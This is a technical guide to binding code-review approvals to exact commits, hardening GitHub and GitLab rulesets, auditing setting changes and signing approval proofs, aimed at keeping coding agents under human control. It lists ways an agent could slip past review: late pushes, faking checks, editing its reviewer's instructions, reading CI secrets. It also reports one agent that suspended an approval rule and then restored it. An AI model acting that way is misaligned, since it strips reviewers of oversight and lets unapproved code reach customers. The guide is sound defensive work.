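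Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, reviews code in a system called Gerrit. According to Chromium's *Gerrit ReAuth*, committers must touch a physical security key to review or upload changes, and passkeys do not satisfy the rule. Software on the laptop cannot press the key, so a touch is better evidence of a person's presence than a password. However, each touch stays valid for 20 hours. If Dana worked under this rule and touched her key at nine in the morning, an agent with access to her credentials could submit reviews until five the next morning.

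Touching a security key also does not identify who touched it. Google's Kreichgauer explained on a web standards mailing list that a website can require the user to enter a PIN or give a fingerprint as well, and that the key's response shows whether this happened. A team that builds its own approval step should require this check for every high-risk approval.

Some systems outside the pull request have similar checks. Microsoft's archived post *multi factor authentication 2fa in release approvals* describes an option that makes approvers sign in again before a release. In *Approval with e-signature*, the business software company ServiceNow describes the same kind of option for approvals in its own system. Either could show that a person agreed to a release or a ticket, but the organization would still have to link that decision to the pull request.

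Even requiring a fresh touch for every approval wouldn't show what Dana thought she was approving. She might touch the key out of habit, or look at c1 while the agent pushes c2. A login or touch proves only that somebody was there, so the shop needs a separate way to prove which code they approved.

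## Tying the approval to the exact code that is merged

On Tuesday at 14:05 Dana approves c1, the commit that raises the refund limit from $50 to $200. At 14:09 the agent pushes c2, which adds a zero and makes the limit $2,000. To keep c2 out of production, the shop needs this sequence:

1. The code host stores Dana's approval with the hash of c1.
2. When c2 arrives and becomes the head commit, the host finds no approval for it and blocks the merge. The approval of c1 stays in the pull request's history, marked as dismissed.
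3. Dana reads what changed between c1 and c2, then approves c2 or asks for a correction.
4. The merge command names the commit that Dana approved last. If the agent has pushed anything since, the host refuses to merge.

GitHub always stores the commit with the approval, but it blocks c2 only if the team has turned on a setting that dismisses stale approvals (those given to an earlier version). Without that setting, c2 could merge on Dana's approval of c1. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, warns that an attacker could use this gap to add dangerous code just before a merge.

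Naming the commit in the merge command protects against a push that arrives between the last check and the merge. According to Manji, Bashi AI's merge script did this. UT Austin similarly recommends rechecking the conditions for any agent action at the last moment and asking for a new approval if anything has changed.

### What an approval should name

Every Git commit points to a tree, which is the complete set of files at that moment. The tree has its own hash, which depends on the files but not on the author, date or history. Two commits with different hashes can therefore have the same tree, which makes the tree useful when merging creates a new commit.

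In the table, m0 is the latest commit on main when Dana approves c1, and T1 is c1's tree.

| Field | Dana's approval | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | The shop's main repository | Someone reuses the approval in a copy of the repository, where c1 has the same hash |
| Target branch | main | An approval meant for a test branch lets the change into production |
| Prior commit on that branch | m0 | Nobody can tell which code Dana expected c1 to join |
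| Head commit | c1 | c2 merges on the approval of c1 |
| Resulting tree | T1 | The merged commit has a new hash, and nobody can easily check that it contains the files Dana approved |
| Approver | Dana's account | An approval from an agent or from the requester counts |
| Time | Tuesday, 14:05 | An approval given after the merge looks like one given before it |
| Rule version | The policy in force that day | Nobody can tell whether one approval was enough or what it meant |

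GitHub's approval record lacks most of these fields. The pull request supplies the repository and the target branch, but somebody can change the target later. The system that merges the change should therefore save all eight fields, along with the commit and tree that entered main.

Until 2023, GitHub could combine approvals from separate pull requests if they had the same head commit and target branch, so a change could merge without enough approvals on any one pull request. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that an approval would count only towards its own pull request. SLSA's *Source* ties approvals to one repository and branch and requires them to cover the final revision.

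### How merging changes the hashes

GitHub's *Pull request merges* describes three ways to merge. A merge commit joins the two branches and keeps c1 in main's history. A squash combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit. A rebase copies each commit in the pull request onto main as a new commit. None of these leaves c1 as the latest commit on main, so an auditor who only compares c1's hash with the latest commit's hash will never find a match.

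Main may also have changed since the approval. Suppose another team merges m1, which applies the refund limit to each item instead of the whole order. The two changes are in different files, so Git can combine them without a conflict.

| Commit | Built on | Tree | Refund limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| m0, main when Dana approves | Earlier code | T0 | $50 per order |
| c1, which Dana approves | m0 | T1 | $200 per order |
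| c2, the agent's later push | c1 | T2 | $2,000 per order |
| Squash or rebase of c1 onto m0 | m0 | T1 | $200 per order |
| Merge commit of m0 and c1 | m0 and c1 | T1 | $200 per order |
| m1, main after the other team's change | m0 | T3 | $50 per item |
| Squash or rebase of c1 onto m1 | m1 | T4 | $200 per item |
| Merge commit of m1 and c1 | m1 and c1 | T4 | $200 per item |

If main is still at m0, the check is easy because the merged commit has the tree T1 whichever method the team uses. If the merge had also included c2, the tree would be T2.

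If main has moved to m1, the merged tree is T4, which Dana never saw. An auditor can have Git combine c1 and m1 again and compare the result with the tree on main. A match means nobody added code during the merge. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, GitHub applies a similar test if either of its two settings for re-approval is on. When someone creates a merge commit by hand and pushes it to a protected branch, GitHub rejects it unless the contents exactly match its own merge. But a match doesn't show that Dana knew about m1. Together, the change she approved and the one the other team approved now let support staff refund $1,000 on an order of five items without asking a manager.

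These comparisons need the original c1, which a squash or rebase leaves out of main's history, so the shop should keep a copy. GitHub also labels a pull request "merged" when the same commits reach main by another route, even if that pull request never met the rules, so the label is not enough evidence of approval.

### When the branch changes after the approval

Code hosts differ on whether Dana must review the change again after main moves. GitHub saves the diff she approved. If stale-approval dismissal is on, GitHub cancels her approval when the diff changes or when the merge base (the last commit the two branches share) brings in new changes. GitHub's current documentation lists the "Update branch" button, which brings the latest main into the pull request, as one possible cause.

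According to the 2023 announcement, approvals would survive most changes to the merge base that introduced nothing new. But at Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed approvals after updates from main, and one engineer told Manji that approving an unchanged diff again was "close to zero effort". Asking for many such approvals may teach reviewers to approve changes without reading them.

If nobody updates the branch, the merge base remains m0, and Dana's approval may still count when c1 is merged into m1. GitHub can require the branch to be up to date before merging, so the update happens where she can see it.

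GitLab's paid plans remove approvals by default when somebody adds changes. GitLab detects changes with Git's patch-id, a hash calculated from the diff without its line numbers, so an approval can remain after a rebase that doesn't change the diff. A team can also choose to remove only the approvals of code owners whose files changed. That saves work, but Dana's approval would then remain after a later commit that changed only files she doesn't own, even if that commit made the refund limit apply to each item.

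By default, Gerrit, the review system that Chromium uses, keeps a review after a rebase if the commit message and the diff, including the surrounding lines, are the same. Its standard label for test results carries over only if the underlying files are the same too, according to Gerrit's *Review Labels*. After m1, Dana's approval would stand, but the tests would have to run again.

Gerrit's approach makes sense for most changes. For the refund limit, the shop could require a new approval whenever main has moved. Applying that rule to every change would force people to repeat many approvals. If 20 approved changes were waiting, the first merge would cancel the other 19 approvals.

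### Approval of the latest push

Even when GitHub dismisses stale approvals, a person can still approve their own code. Suppose the agent opens the pull request and Sam, the engineer who gave it the task, pushes a correction himself. GitHub cancels Dana's approval, but Sam can approve the new version because he is not the pull request's author. GitHub's latest-push rule prevents this by requiring an approval from someone other than the person who pushed last. Houwing's *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy* reports that, under this rule, a reviewer who applies a suggested edit can no longer approve and merge the change alone.

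The latest-push rule leaves older approvals in force, so it does not replace dismissal. If the shop required two approvals, Dana could approve c1 and her colleague Lee could approve c2. Both approvals would count, although only Lee had seen c2. GitHub says dismissal is safer for teams worried about someone adding unapproved code to an approved pull request. In its *Branch protection rules*, the UK Health Security Agency requires both settings and up-to-date branches.

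The rule also depends only on which account pushed. If Sam asks the agent to push the correction from the agent's account, he can approve it without breaking the rule, so the shop still has to stop people from approving changes they asked for.

If Dana clicks "Update branch", she may become the last person to push and be unable to give the approval that the rule requires. Manji did not test whether GitHub treats such an update as a push that needs review. *GitHub configuration guidelines*, from the code review tool company Graphite, says that changing a pull request's target branch does count as one. The shop should try both in a test repository. It should also check any merge tool that evaluates the rules itself. Mergify, for instance, began to apply the latest-push rule only in 2026, according to its *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026).

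### Testing the combined result in a merge queue

A merge queue tests approved pull requests together before they enter main. If m1 and c1 are both waiting, GitHub creates one temporary branch with main and m1 and another with main, m1 and c1, then runs the required checks on each. The second branch contains T4, so a test that tries to refund a five-item order could catch the $1,000 refund even though both changes pass their tests separately.

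If m1 fails its test, GitHub removes it from the queue and rebuilds the branch for c1 without it. Moving another pull request to the front also forces a rebuild. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, these temporary branches have different hashes from the pull request. The record should therefore include both the commit that Dana approved and the one that the CI service tested. GitHub sends the tested commit's hash to the CI service as `head_sha` when it requests the tests (GitHub, 2022).

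If the team turns off the queue setting "Only merge non-failing pull requests", a change that failed its own tests can still merge as part of a group, as long as the last change in the group passes. An auditor would then have to look for the group's test result.

The queue checks the branch's review rule before a pull request joins, but nobody reviews the combined code. If no test covers a five-item refund, T4 can reach production even though every approval was given and every check passed.

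### Stacked pull requests

In a stack, each pull request builds on the branch of the one below it. GitHub began a public preview of built-in support for stacks on 30 July 2026, according to Private DevOps' *GitHub stacked pull requests public preview*. GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* recommends stacks for agents that complete one task and then start another that depends on it. Each pull request shows only its own changes, so it is quicker to review and the reviewer is less likely to skim it.

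However, this can hide how the changes work together. Suppose the lower pull request applies the refund limit per item and the upper one raises it to $200. Lee approves the lower one and Dana approves the upper one. The head commit of the upper pull request contains both changes, so its tree is T4. Dana's approval is tied to a commit with exactly the files that will go live, but the diff she read contained only the new limit.

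Every pull request in a stack must meet the rules of the branch the stack will finally merge into, according to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*. That ensures approval of every part, but it doesn't require anyone to review the combined change. For a high-risk stack, the shop should also have one payments code owner review the full difference between main and the top of the stack, and record that approval separately. When an agent at Bashi AI folded a stack into its lowest pull request, GitHub cancelled the earlier approval and an engineer approved the combined revision, but the record doesn't show how closely the engineer reviewed it.

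Merging part of a stack also changes the hashes of the remaining commits. GitHub's *FAQ* gives an example with three stacked pull requests that add commits A and B, C and D, and E and F, respectively. If a team squashes the lower two into main, they become two new commits, S1 and S2, and GitHub copies E and F on top of them. An approval that named F then refers to a commit that is no longer on the branch.

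In GitLab's *Add support to keep approvals in a stacked Merge Request*, a user reports that merging the lower request in a stack removed the approvals from the upper one. Graphite rebases pull requests as it merges them, so it requires customers to turn off both stale-approval dismissal and the latest-push rule. It offers a replacement, *dismiss-stale-approvals*, which cancels an approval only if the diff has changed. The replacement runs as a CI job defined in the repository, so a person needs to approve changes to the job's definition, as with any other CI definition.

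A slower procedure avoids relying on the old approval. *Review stacked pull requests*, a guide from the software project Extra Codeowners, tells reviewers that after the lower pull request merges, they should confirm the new head commit, reread the changed files and make sure the checks ran on that commit.

### Conditions in the text of an approval

Reviewers sometimes approve a change on the condition that somebody fixes something first. On 16 October, an engineer at Bashi AI approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that the software would otherwise accept as valid. Manji found that GitHub had recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to add one of the fixes.

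The same would happen if Dana wrote "Approved, provided that refunds over $100 alert the payments team". The code host would count the approval without enforcing the condition. She should choose "Request changes" instead, and approve the new head commit once it contains the alert. If the condition can be met only after the merge, such as watching refunds for a week, she should approve only if she would accept the change even if the condition were never met.

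The shop should use Dana's everyday account to test whether a request for changes blocks the merge. GitHub says that when a reviewer with administrator rights requests changes, that reviewer must approve before the merge, but Dana's everyday account has no such rights. If she is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss her request. That could include the coding agent, since it can push to the repository, so the shop should use GitHub's option to let only named people dismiss reviews.

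In Gerrit, a reviewer's −2, the strongest negative vote, blocks every later version of the code until that reviewer changes the vote, but code needs a +2 approval that applies to its latest version to be merged.

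## Keeping the approval rule in repository settings

The code host already stores Dana's approval and performs the merge, so the most direct way to require her approval is to write the rule into the repository's settings. The shop needs no extra service or signing key, but it has to trust the host and everyone who can edit those settings.

### How the host decides whether to merge

When a person or program asks GitHub to merge the refund change into main, the answer depends on five questions:

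1. Which rules cover main?
2. Is the account that asked for the merge exempt from any of them?
3. Are there enough valid approvals, and has any reviewer asked for changes?
4. Do the changed files need approval from a particular person or team?
5. Have the required checks succeeded on the head commit?

The rules can come from branch protection or from rulesets. Branch protection is the older feature, and only one branch protection rule applies to a branch at a time. A ruleset is a named list of rules, and several rulesets can cover the same branch. GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that GitHub combines these rulesets with any branch protection and applies the strictest version of a rule where they differ. If one ruleset requires one approval and another requires two, a change needs two.

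An organization, the account that owns a company's repositories, can also apply one ruleset to many repositories. Kaschimer (2026), in *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*, gives the example of one ruleset replacing 200 separate configuration changes. An organization ruleset is also safer, because someone who administers only the refund repository cannot edit it. An agent that gained control of that repository could remove only the local rules.

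Private repositories need a paid GitHub plan to use any ruleset. GitHub's page refers to both Team and Enterprise customers in one sentence about organization-wide rulesets but only to Enterprise customers in another, so an organization on the Team plan can check its own settings to see whether it has them.

### Who can skip the rule

Under branch protection, administrators can bypass the rule unless the team turns on an option that applies it to them too, according to Kertos' *Ensure code owner approval is required for owned code changes*. A ruleset, by contrast, blocks everyone, including administrators, unless they are on its bypass list, as Kaschimer notes in an example about release tags. An administrator can still edit the ruleset, but that is a separate step and leaves its own trace.

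A ruleset's bypass list can contain roles, teams and apps. Since May 2026, the lists in a repository's own rulesets can also name individual users and service accounts (GitHub, *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming*, 2026). Each ruleset has its own list, so an exemption from one doesn't apply to the others. In an example from GitHub (2023), a bot can skip the status checks in one ruleset, but another ruleset with an empty bypass list still requires a pull request and blocks deletion of the branch. The shop should put its approval rule in a ruleset with an empty bypass list and keep any exemptions in other rulesets.

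Exemptions can outlast the reasons for them. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (November 2025) announced that administrators could exempt Copilot's coding agent from rulesets, partly because it could not sign its commits. The agent now signs them, so a team that granted an exemption for that reason no longer needs it. If the same ruleset also requires approval, the exemption may let the agent bypass that requirement too.

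Third-party merge services may also need a bypass. Mergify asks customers who use rulesets to exempt it from every ruleset on a branch it queues. Mergify then reads the rules and converts them into its own merge conditions. In GitHub's exempt mode, the rules do not run for the exempted account and GitHub records no bypass, so the customer would depend on Mergify to enforce the approval rule.

### Settings and files

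An agent that can push to its own branch can propose changes to any file in the repository, but not to its settings. Those settings include the number of required approvals, the bypass list and the names of the required checks. The team needs a rule to protect the list of code owners, the CI definitions and the tests, because they are files.

GitHub looks for a CODEOWNERS file in the `.github` folder, then in the main folder, then in `docs`, and uses the first one it finds. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that each file governs a single branch. If the agent removes Dana from the file on its own branch, she remains an owner on the main branch until that edit merges. The file should therefore name an owner for CODEOWNERS in all three locations. Otherwise, if the shop kept its file in the main folder, an agent could add one in `.github` that overrode it.

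Small mistakes in this file can remove an approval requirement without any warning:

- The last matching line decides the owner, as the training company KodeKloud explains in its course notes. If a line for the payments folder comes before a line for all Python files, the second line's owner gets the Python files in payments.
- GitHub silently ignores an owner who lacks write access, according to SSW's *Team as code owners*.
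- A file that matches no line needs no owner's approval.
- If a line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough.

In February 2026, GitHub made a similar rule generally available. It is stored in the settings, so no pull request can change it, which is an advantage for a team worried about agents. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes how a ruleset can require approvals from a named team for certain files. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists limits of 15 teams and 10 approvals per team. The rule accepts only teams, so it does not work in repositories that belong to an individual. GitHub presents it as an addition to CODEOWNERS, which can also name individuals.

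CI definitions need protection before the merge too, because the CI service may run the agent's edited version as soon as the agent pushes it. When Copilot pushes, GitHub makes these runs wait for a person's approval. Administrators can turn this requirement off, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), but the shop should leave it on. For other agents, a push ruleset can reject any push that changes the workflow files (GitHub's CI definitions), except from accounts on its bypass list. This also prevents agents from suggesting improvements to those files. Push rulesets require at least the Team plan and work only in private or internal repositories.

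An agent might also fake a test result. Any account with write permission can set any status check to "success" unless the rule names the app that must report it. Naming the CI service's app stops an agent from posting a result with its own token, but the agent can still fake one by editing a workflow that reports through that app. Customers on GitHub's Enterprise Cloud plan can instead require a workflow from a fixed branch, tag or commit, as GitHub describes. The workflow's tests may still come from the pull request, so edits to them need an owner's approval as well.

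### An example for the refund repository

The shop could use this ruleset. Each team in it contains only people.

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Organization | An administrator of this repository alone cannot weaken it |
| Branches | `main` and `release/**` | The pattern also covers release branches that nobody has created yet |
| Enforcement | Active | A disabled ruleset blocks nothing |
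| Bypass list | Empty | No account can merge without the approval |
| Deletions and force pushes | Blocked | Nobody can replace the branch's history with unapproved commits |
| Pull request | Required | A direct push would avoid review |
| Approvals | 1 | A change that no team rule covers still needs an approval |
| Engineers team | 1 approval for `*`, except `!docs/help/**` | A person approves everything but the help pages |
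| Payments team | 1 approval for `payments/**`, `tests/payments/**` and `config/refunds.yml` | The refund limit and the tests that check it have the same owner |
| Security team | 1 approval for `auth/**` and `tests/auth/**` | An error here can expose every account |
| Platform team | 1 approval for `.github/**`, `CODEOWNERS`, `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `GEMINI.md` and `REVIEW.md` | These files control checks, owners and agents |
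| Code-owner review | Required | It adds a second barrier if a pattern above is wrong |
| Stale approvals and latest push | Dismiss old approvals; require approval of the latest push | c2 cannot merge on the approval of c1 |
| Dismissing reviews | Administrators only | An agent with write permission cannot clear Dana's objection |
| Required check | `tests`, from the CI app only, on an up-to-date branch | An agent cannot post the result itself, and the tests run on current code |

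The matching CODEOWNERS file goes in `.github`, with the general line first because later lines override it:

```text
*                      @shop/engineers
/docs/help/
/auth/                 @shop/security
/tests/auth/           @shop/security
/payments/             @shop/payments
/tests/payments/       @shop/payments
/config/refunds.yml    @shop/payments
/.github/              @shop/platform
CODEOWNERS             @shop/platform
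CLAUDE.md              @shop/platform
AGENTS.md              @shop/platform
GEMINI.md              @shop/platform
REVIEW.md              @shop/platform
```

The line for help pages lists no owner, so those pages have no code owner. It covers `docs/help` rather than the whole `docs` folder because `docs` is one of the places where GitHub looks for a CODEOWNERS file.

This setup is stricter than the shop's written policy, which lets new tests merge without approval. A path pattern cannot distinguish a new test from an edited one, so an engineer has to approve both. If the shop's agent has its own account and is not Copilot, the engineers and payments teams should each require two approvals, so that the requester cannot be the only approver.

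The shop should test every pattern with a harmless pull request. On plans that offer an "Evaluate" mode, it can first run the ruleset without blocking anything, and GitHub will list the actions that would have broken a rule. Somebody must then switch the ruleset to "Active". Xygeni's *Ineffective GitHub ruleset* warns, among other faults, about rulesets left in the wrong mode, because reviewers may assume that they are protecting the branch.

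Branch protection cannot require a set number of approvals from a named team. For repositories that still use it, Charlie Labs suggests listing a team of people in CODEOWNERS, with a pattern that matches every file, and requiring code-owner review.

### When Copilot's approval counts

The option to count Copilot's approvals, which GitHub announced on 1 September 2026, is still in public preview. An enterprise can forbid the option or let each organization decide, and an organization can leave the choice to its repositories.

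If the shop enabled it for every path, a general rule requiring one approval would no longer require a person to approve the change, and a rule requiring two would guarantee approval by only one person. Copilot could even have written the change itself, because in August GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests from bots, including GitHub's own coding agent.

GitHub's announcement and its two guides to Copilot code review do not mention code owners. GitHub states that Copilot's approval satisfies the "required-approval rule the same way a teammate's approval would". The separate rules for owners and teams are stricter. An owner's approval must come from someone named in CODEOWNERS, and a team's approval must come from a member with write permission. So Copilot's approval should not satisfy either rule if Copilot is neither named in CODEOWNERS nor a member of the team,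 but this is an inference from the two sets of rules. The shop should confirm it by letting Copilot approve a change to a payments file and checking that the merge remains blocked, and should repeat the test from time to time while the feature is in preview.

GitHub describes the file-path limit in two ways. Its announcement refers to paths that Copilot is allowed to approve, while its usage guide says the paths control which of Copilot's approvals count. If the guide is right, an auditor could find a Copilot approval in the record that did not count toward the merge. Neither document explains what happens when a pull request contains both permitted and other files, so the shop should test that too.

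The shop could reasonably let Copilot approve changes only in `docs/help/**`. This would supply the one approval that help pages need, while the team rules keep a person involved in everything else. The path limit matters because Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review. An agent could edit `REVIEW.md` in the same pull request that changes the refund limit, and so influence its own reviewer. Under the example ruleset, that edit would need the platform team's approval. Copilot also does not review some files, including `package.json`, which lists the outside code a program depends on. GitHub advises customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

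### Labels, comments and commit trailers

Some teams record approval less formally, with an "approved" label, a "looks good" comment, or a trailer, which is a line at the end of a commit message such as "Reviewed-by: Dana". All three are easy to search, but they are poor evidence that a person approved the change.

A label belongs to the pull request, not to a commit, so a label that Dana adds to c1 is still there after the agent pushes c2. An agent may also have permission to add the label itself. A comment shows which account wrote it, but GitHub lets people with write permission edit other people's comments, and a comment does not count towards an approval rule. Whoever writes a commit also writes its trailer, so the agent can put Dana's name in c2. The commit hash then protects the trailer from later edits, even if Dana never approved the change.

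Labels and comments can still help people find a discussion or see a change's tier. But if the shop builds a merge script that treats the "approved" label as permission, anyone who can add the label can approve changes.

### The same rule on GitLab

GitLab's settings have different names, and most of the ones that matter need a paid plan:

| GitHub | GitLab | What to set |
|---|---|---|
| Branch protection or ruleset | Protected branch | Let nobody push directly, so every change needs a merge request |
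| Required approvals | Approval rules | Use a paid plan, because approvals on the free plan are optional |
| Code-owner review | Code owner approval on a protected branch | Turn it on for main and every release branch |
| Organization ruleset | Group settings, or approval policies on the Ultimate plan | Keep the policies in a separate project that agents cannot change |
| Bypass list | Roles allowed to push, and exceptions to approval policies | Leave out every agent's service account |

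By default, GitLab lets users change the approval rules on an individual merge request. An agent with the Developer role might then be able to remove a requirement from its own merge request, so the shop should turn on the project setting that prevents such edits.

### What the shop has to trust

With either host, the approval rule works only if the host applies it honestly, few people are administrators, no agent can edit the settings, and the rule covers every branch that can reach production. How much protection remains depends on what the agent can access.

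If the agent can push only to its own branch, these settings work well, because the host blocks c2 until Dana approves it. The remaining risk is deploying from a branch that the rule does not cover. If somebody configures the servers to install code from a `hotfix` branch, for example, the rule on main no longer protects customers. The deployment system should therefore accept code only from branches that the ruleset covers. If the shop deploys from release tags, they need their own ruleset.

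An agent that can edit CI definitions still needs Dana's approval, but she may rely on a meaningless test result. Blocking pushes that change workflow files, or requiring a workflow from a fixed commit, reduces that risk.

If the agent holds Dana's credentials, the repository settings provide almost no protection, so the shop has to rely on separate identities and a check that a person is present.

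An agent with administrator rights can suspend the approval rule and then restore it, as one did at Bashi AI. Keeping the ruleset at the organization level helps if the agent administers only one repository. GitHub's *December ‘25 enterprise roundup* (2025) reports that organizations can also stop repository administrators from installing apps. This closes one route to new permissions. But if the agent controls the whole organization, the organization can at best detect the change afterwards.

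An attacker who controls the host could falsify the approvals, the settings and the log. The shop would then need evidence from outside the host, such as earlier copies of the log, or approvals signed with a key that the host does not hold.

### Checking the settings and their history

The shop should start with a baseline, a reviewed record of the intended settings. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) publishes one that sorts ruleset settings into "must", "should" and "may". It lists at least one approval under "must" and code-owner review under "may". The shop's baseline should also include the bypass lists, the members of each approving team, the administrators, the installed apps and the paths that Copilot may approve.

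A scheduled job then exports the current settings and compares them with the baseline. Anyone who can read a repository can view its active rulesets, so an auditor can check most rules without administrator access. However, GitHub's API returns the bypass list only to accounts that can edit the ruleset. The job therefore needs a credential with that access, and it should run on a system that no agent can reach.

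Such a comparison can find changes that nobody on the team meant to make. When GitHub released Code Quality on 20 July 2026, enabling it in a repository also created a ruleset that requested Copilot reviews. After complaints, GitHub (2026) stopped creating these rulesets in August and turned off the settings in the existing ones. The extra reviews did not weaken anyone's approval rule, but a team with a baseline would have noticed both changes.

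If a script suspends the rule for ten seconds, an hourly export has a 1 in 360 chance of catching it. The shop therefore also needs the audit log, where GitHub records changes to settings as they happen. These events matter most:

| What happened | Event in GitHub's audit log |
|---|---|
| Someone overrode branch protection | `protected_branch.policy_override` |
| Someone changed the number of approvals | `protected_branch.update_required_approving_review_count` |
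| Someone changed whether administrators are exempt | `protected_branch.update_admin_enforced` |
| Someone removed branch protection | `protected_branch.destroy` |
| Someone created, edited or deleted a ruleset | `repository_ruleset.create`, `repository_ruleset.update` or `repository_ruleset.destroy` |
| Someone joined an approving team | `team.add_member` |

The "Rule Insights" page also lists bypasses of rulesets, except those by exempt accounts. The shop should therefore treat any exempt account's merges as unchecked and review them separately.

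GitHub normally keeps an organization's audit log for 180 days, but Git events such as pushes for only seven. It also keeps earlier versions of a ruleset for 180 days. Much of this evidence would be gone before an annual audit. Enterprise Cloud customers can stream the log continuously to their own storage, while an owner on a smaller plan has to export it by hand. GitLab provides audit events for projects and groups on its Premium plan and streaming on Ultimate. Event names and retention periods can change, so the shop should trigger each event in a test repository and confirm that it appears in the stored copy.

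Agents must not be able to write to that storage, and the code host's administrators should not be able to either. Storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period is best. If log entries stop arriving, the shop should find out why, because somebody may have switched off the stream.

Every bypass and every rule change needs an explanation from a named person. The investigator should ask that person directly, through a channel that agents cannot use, and compare the answer with a written request for the change. If the rule was ever weaker than the baseline, even for seconds, the investigator should list every merge in that period and have a payments, security or platform owner review the ones that touched their code. This applies even if the settings are now correct.

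## Keeping the proof of approval behind CI secrets

If somebody suspends the approval rule for ten seconds and merges c2, no other repository setting stops the servers from installing the $2,000 refund limit. The shop can add a second barrier by making its deployment system reject any payments change that lacks a signed proof of approval. A CI job signs the proof with a key, which the CI service gives to the job only after a person approves.

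### From Dana's decision to a signed proof

On GitHub, the shop can store its signing key in an environment, a named set of secrets and rules in the repository's settings. Teams mostly use environments to require approval before a job deploys to the live servers. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, when an environment requires approval, a job cannot read the environment's secrets until a listed reviewer approves the job. The shop can name the environment `payments-approval` and list the payments team as its reviewers.

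For the refund change, the process would run like this:

1. Dana reads c1 and approves it in the pull request, as before.
2. The merging agent starts the approval workflow from main and gives it the pull request's number and the hash of c1.
3. A first job, which has no key, confirms that c1 is the head commit and displays its hash with a link to the diff.
4. A second job asks for the `payments-approval` environment, and GitHub makes it wait.
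5. Dana checks that the hash is the one she reviewed and clicks "Approve and deploy". According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the job can then use the environment's secrets.
6. The job looks up who approved it, signs a short record called the payload, and saves both in storage that no agent can write to.
7. A separate program verifies the signature before the merge, and the deployment system verifies it again before installing the code.

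The button's label is misleading here because the job deploys nothing. GitHub also creates a deployment record whenever a job uses an environment (GitHub, *Managing environments for deployment*). An auditor will therefore find "deployments" to `payments-approval` on days when the shop released no code.

The payload contains the fields that tie an approval to exact code, along with the CI run and the name of the key:

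```json
{
  "repository": "shop/store",
  "target_branch": "main",
  "prior_commit": "m0",
  "head_commit": "c1",
  "resulting_tree": "T1",
  "approver": "dana",
  "signed_at": "2026-10-20T14:07:30Z",
  "rule_version": "policy-7",
  "ci_run": "81245",
  "key": "payments-2026-b"
}
```

A real payload would have full hashes in place of m0, c1 and T1. The job signs the exact bytes of this text, and the checking program has to verify those same bytes, because even an extra space would make verification fail.

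When the agent pushes c2 at 14:09, the head commit no longer matches the proof and the check fails. If the agent copies the proof and replaces c1 with c2, the signature is no longer valid.

Checking the prior commit prevents someone from using a genuine proof twice. Suppose c1 goes live, support staff refund too much, and the shop reverts the change. Main now has the same files as before, so merging the change again would produce T1, the tree recorded in Dana's proof. But the latest commit on main is now the revert, not m0, so the check rejects the old proof and Dana has to decide again. The comparison also fails if another team's change reaches main first, so Dana would have to approve again.

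The approver's name has to come from GitHub, not from the agent that started the run. GitHub's API provides a review history for each run, and hugo697's *Get the review history for a workflow run* is a short script that downloads it. If the history contains no approval from a member of the payments team, the job should stop without signing.

### Who can get the key

A secret doesn't protect the proof of approval if every job in the repository can use it. GitHub's *Secure use reference* warns that any user with write access can read all the secrets configured in a repository, and a coding agent needs write access to push its branch. The agent could therefore read the secret and sign an approval of c2. GitHub hides secrets that appear in logs, but the same guide says this isn't guaranteed to work.

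Putting the key in an environment helps only if the environment has the right rules. GitHub (2021) recommends three measures for a deployment key, and they also suit a signing key: accept jobs only from main, give the workflow files a code owner, and require that owner's review before changes enter main. The shop's ruleset already covers the last two. For the environment itself, it needs these settings:

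- **Reviewers.** List the payments team, with only people in it. GitHub allows up to six people or teams, and one approval is enough, so a single environment cannot require two. The shop would need a second environment with different reviewers.
- **Self-review.** Stop people from approving runs that they started. This setting does not consider who requested the code. If the merging agent starts every run, Sam could still approve his own request if he belonged to the payments team, so the signing job should also compare the approver with the requester.
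- **Administrator override.** Turn it off. By default, administrators can make a waiting job proceed without a reviewer.
- **Branches.** Name main explicitly. The option "Protected branches only" admits every branch if the repository has no branch protection rules, and the shop keeps its rules in a ruleset.

In private repositories, required reviewers are available only on GitHub's Enterprise plan. A company on the Team plan can store a key in an environment and limit it to the main branch, but GitHub will release the key without waiting for anyone's approval.

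The restriction to main matters because the agent can edit the signing workflow on its own branch. Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has checked an environment's branch rule against the reference a job runs on, according to *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). An ordinary pull request job runs on a temporary merge reference, so it can't get the key if the rule names only main. GitHub suggests adding a pattern for those references if existing jobs stop working. That may be reasonable for a test environment, but on `payments-approval` it would let the agent's version of the workflow request the key.

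The proofs are better protected if the workflow and its environment are in a separate repository that no coding agent can write to. The workflow then needs permission to read the shop's main repository, but an agent that controls that repository cannot change how the proofs are made.

Even on main, most jobs should never receive the key:

- jobs that run, build or test code from a pull request
- jobs in which an AI agent writes, reviews or repairs code
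- jobs that install outside packages, or use third-party components that the shop has not fixed to an exact commit
- jobs on a machine that other jobs also use.

The signing job should read the approval, sign the payload and finish. It should treat everything in the pull request as data, including the title and description. OWASP also advises teams to give AI review bots only the permissions they need and to run them away from production secrets. Jobs on a company's own CI machines are not isolated from one another, even when they use environments. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends machines that the company destroys after each job.

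These precautions are worth the effort because attackers increasingly target CI systems, as GitHub (2026) acknowledges in its March 2026 security plans. GitHub intends to introduce secrets tied to a particular branch, environment or workflow file, and to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets. It aimed to preview the new kind of secret within three to six months, so a team should check what its GitHub plan now offers before relying on either change.

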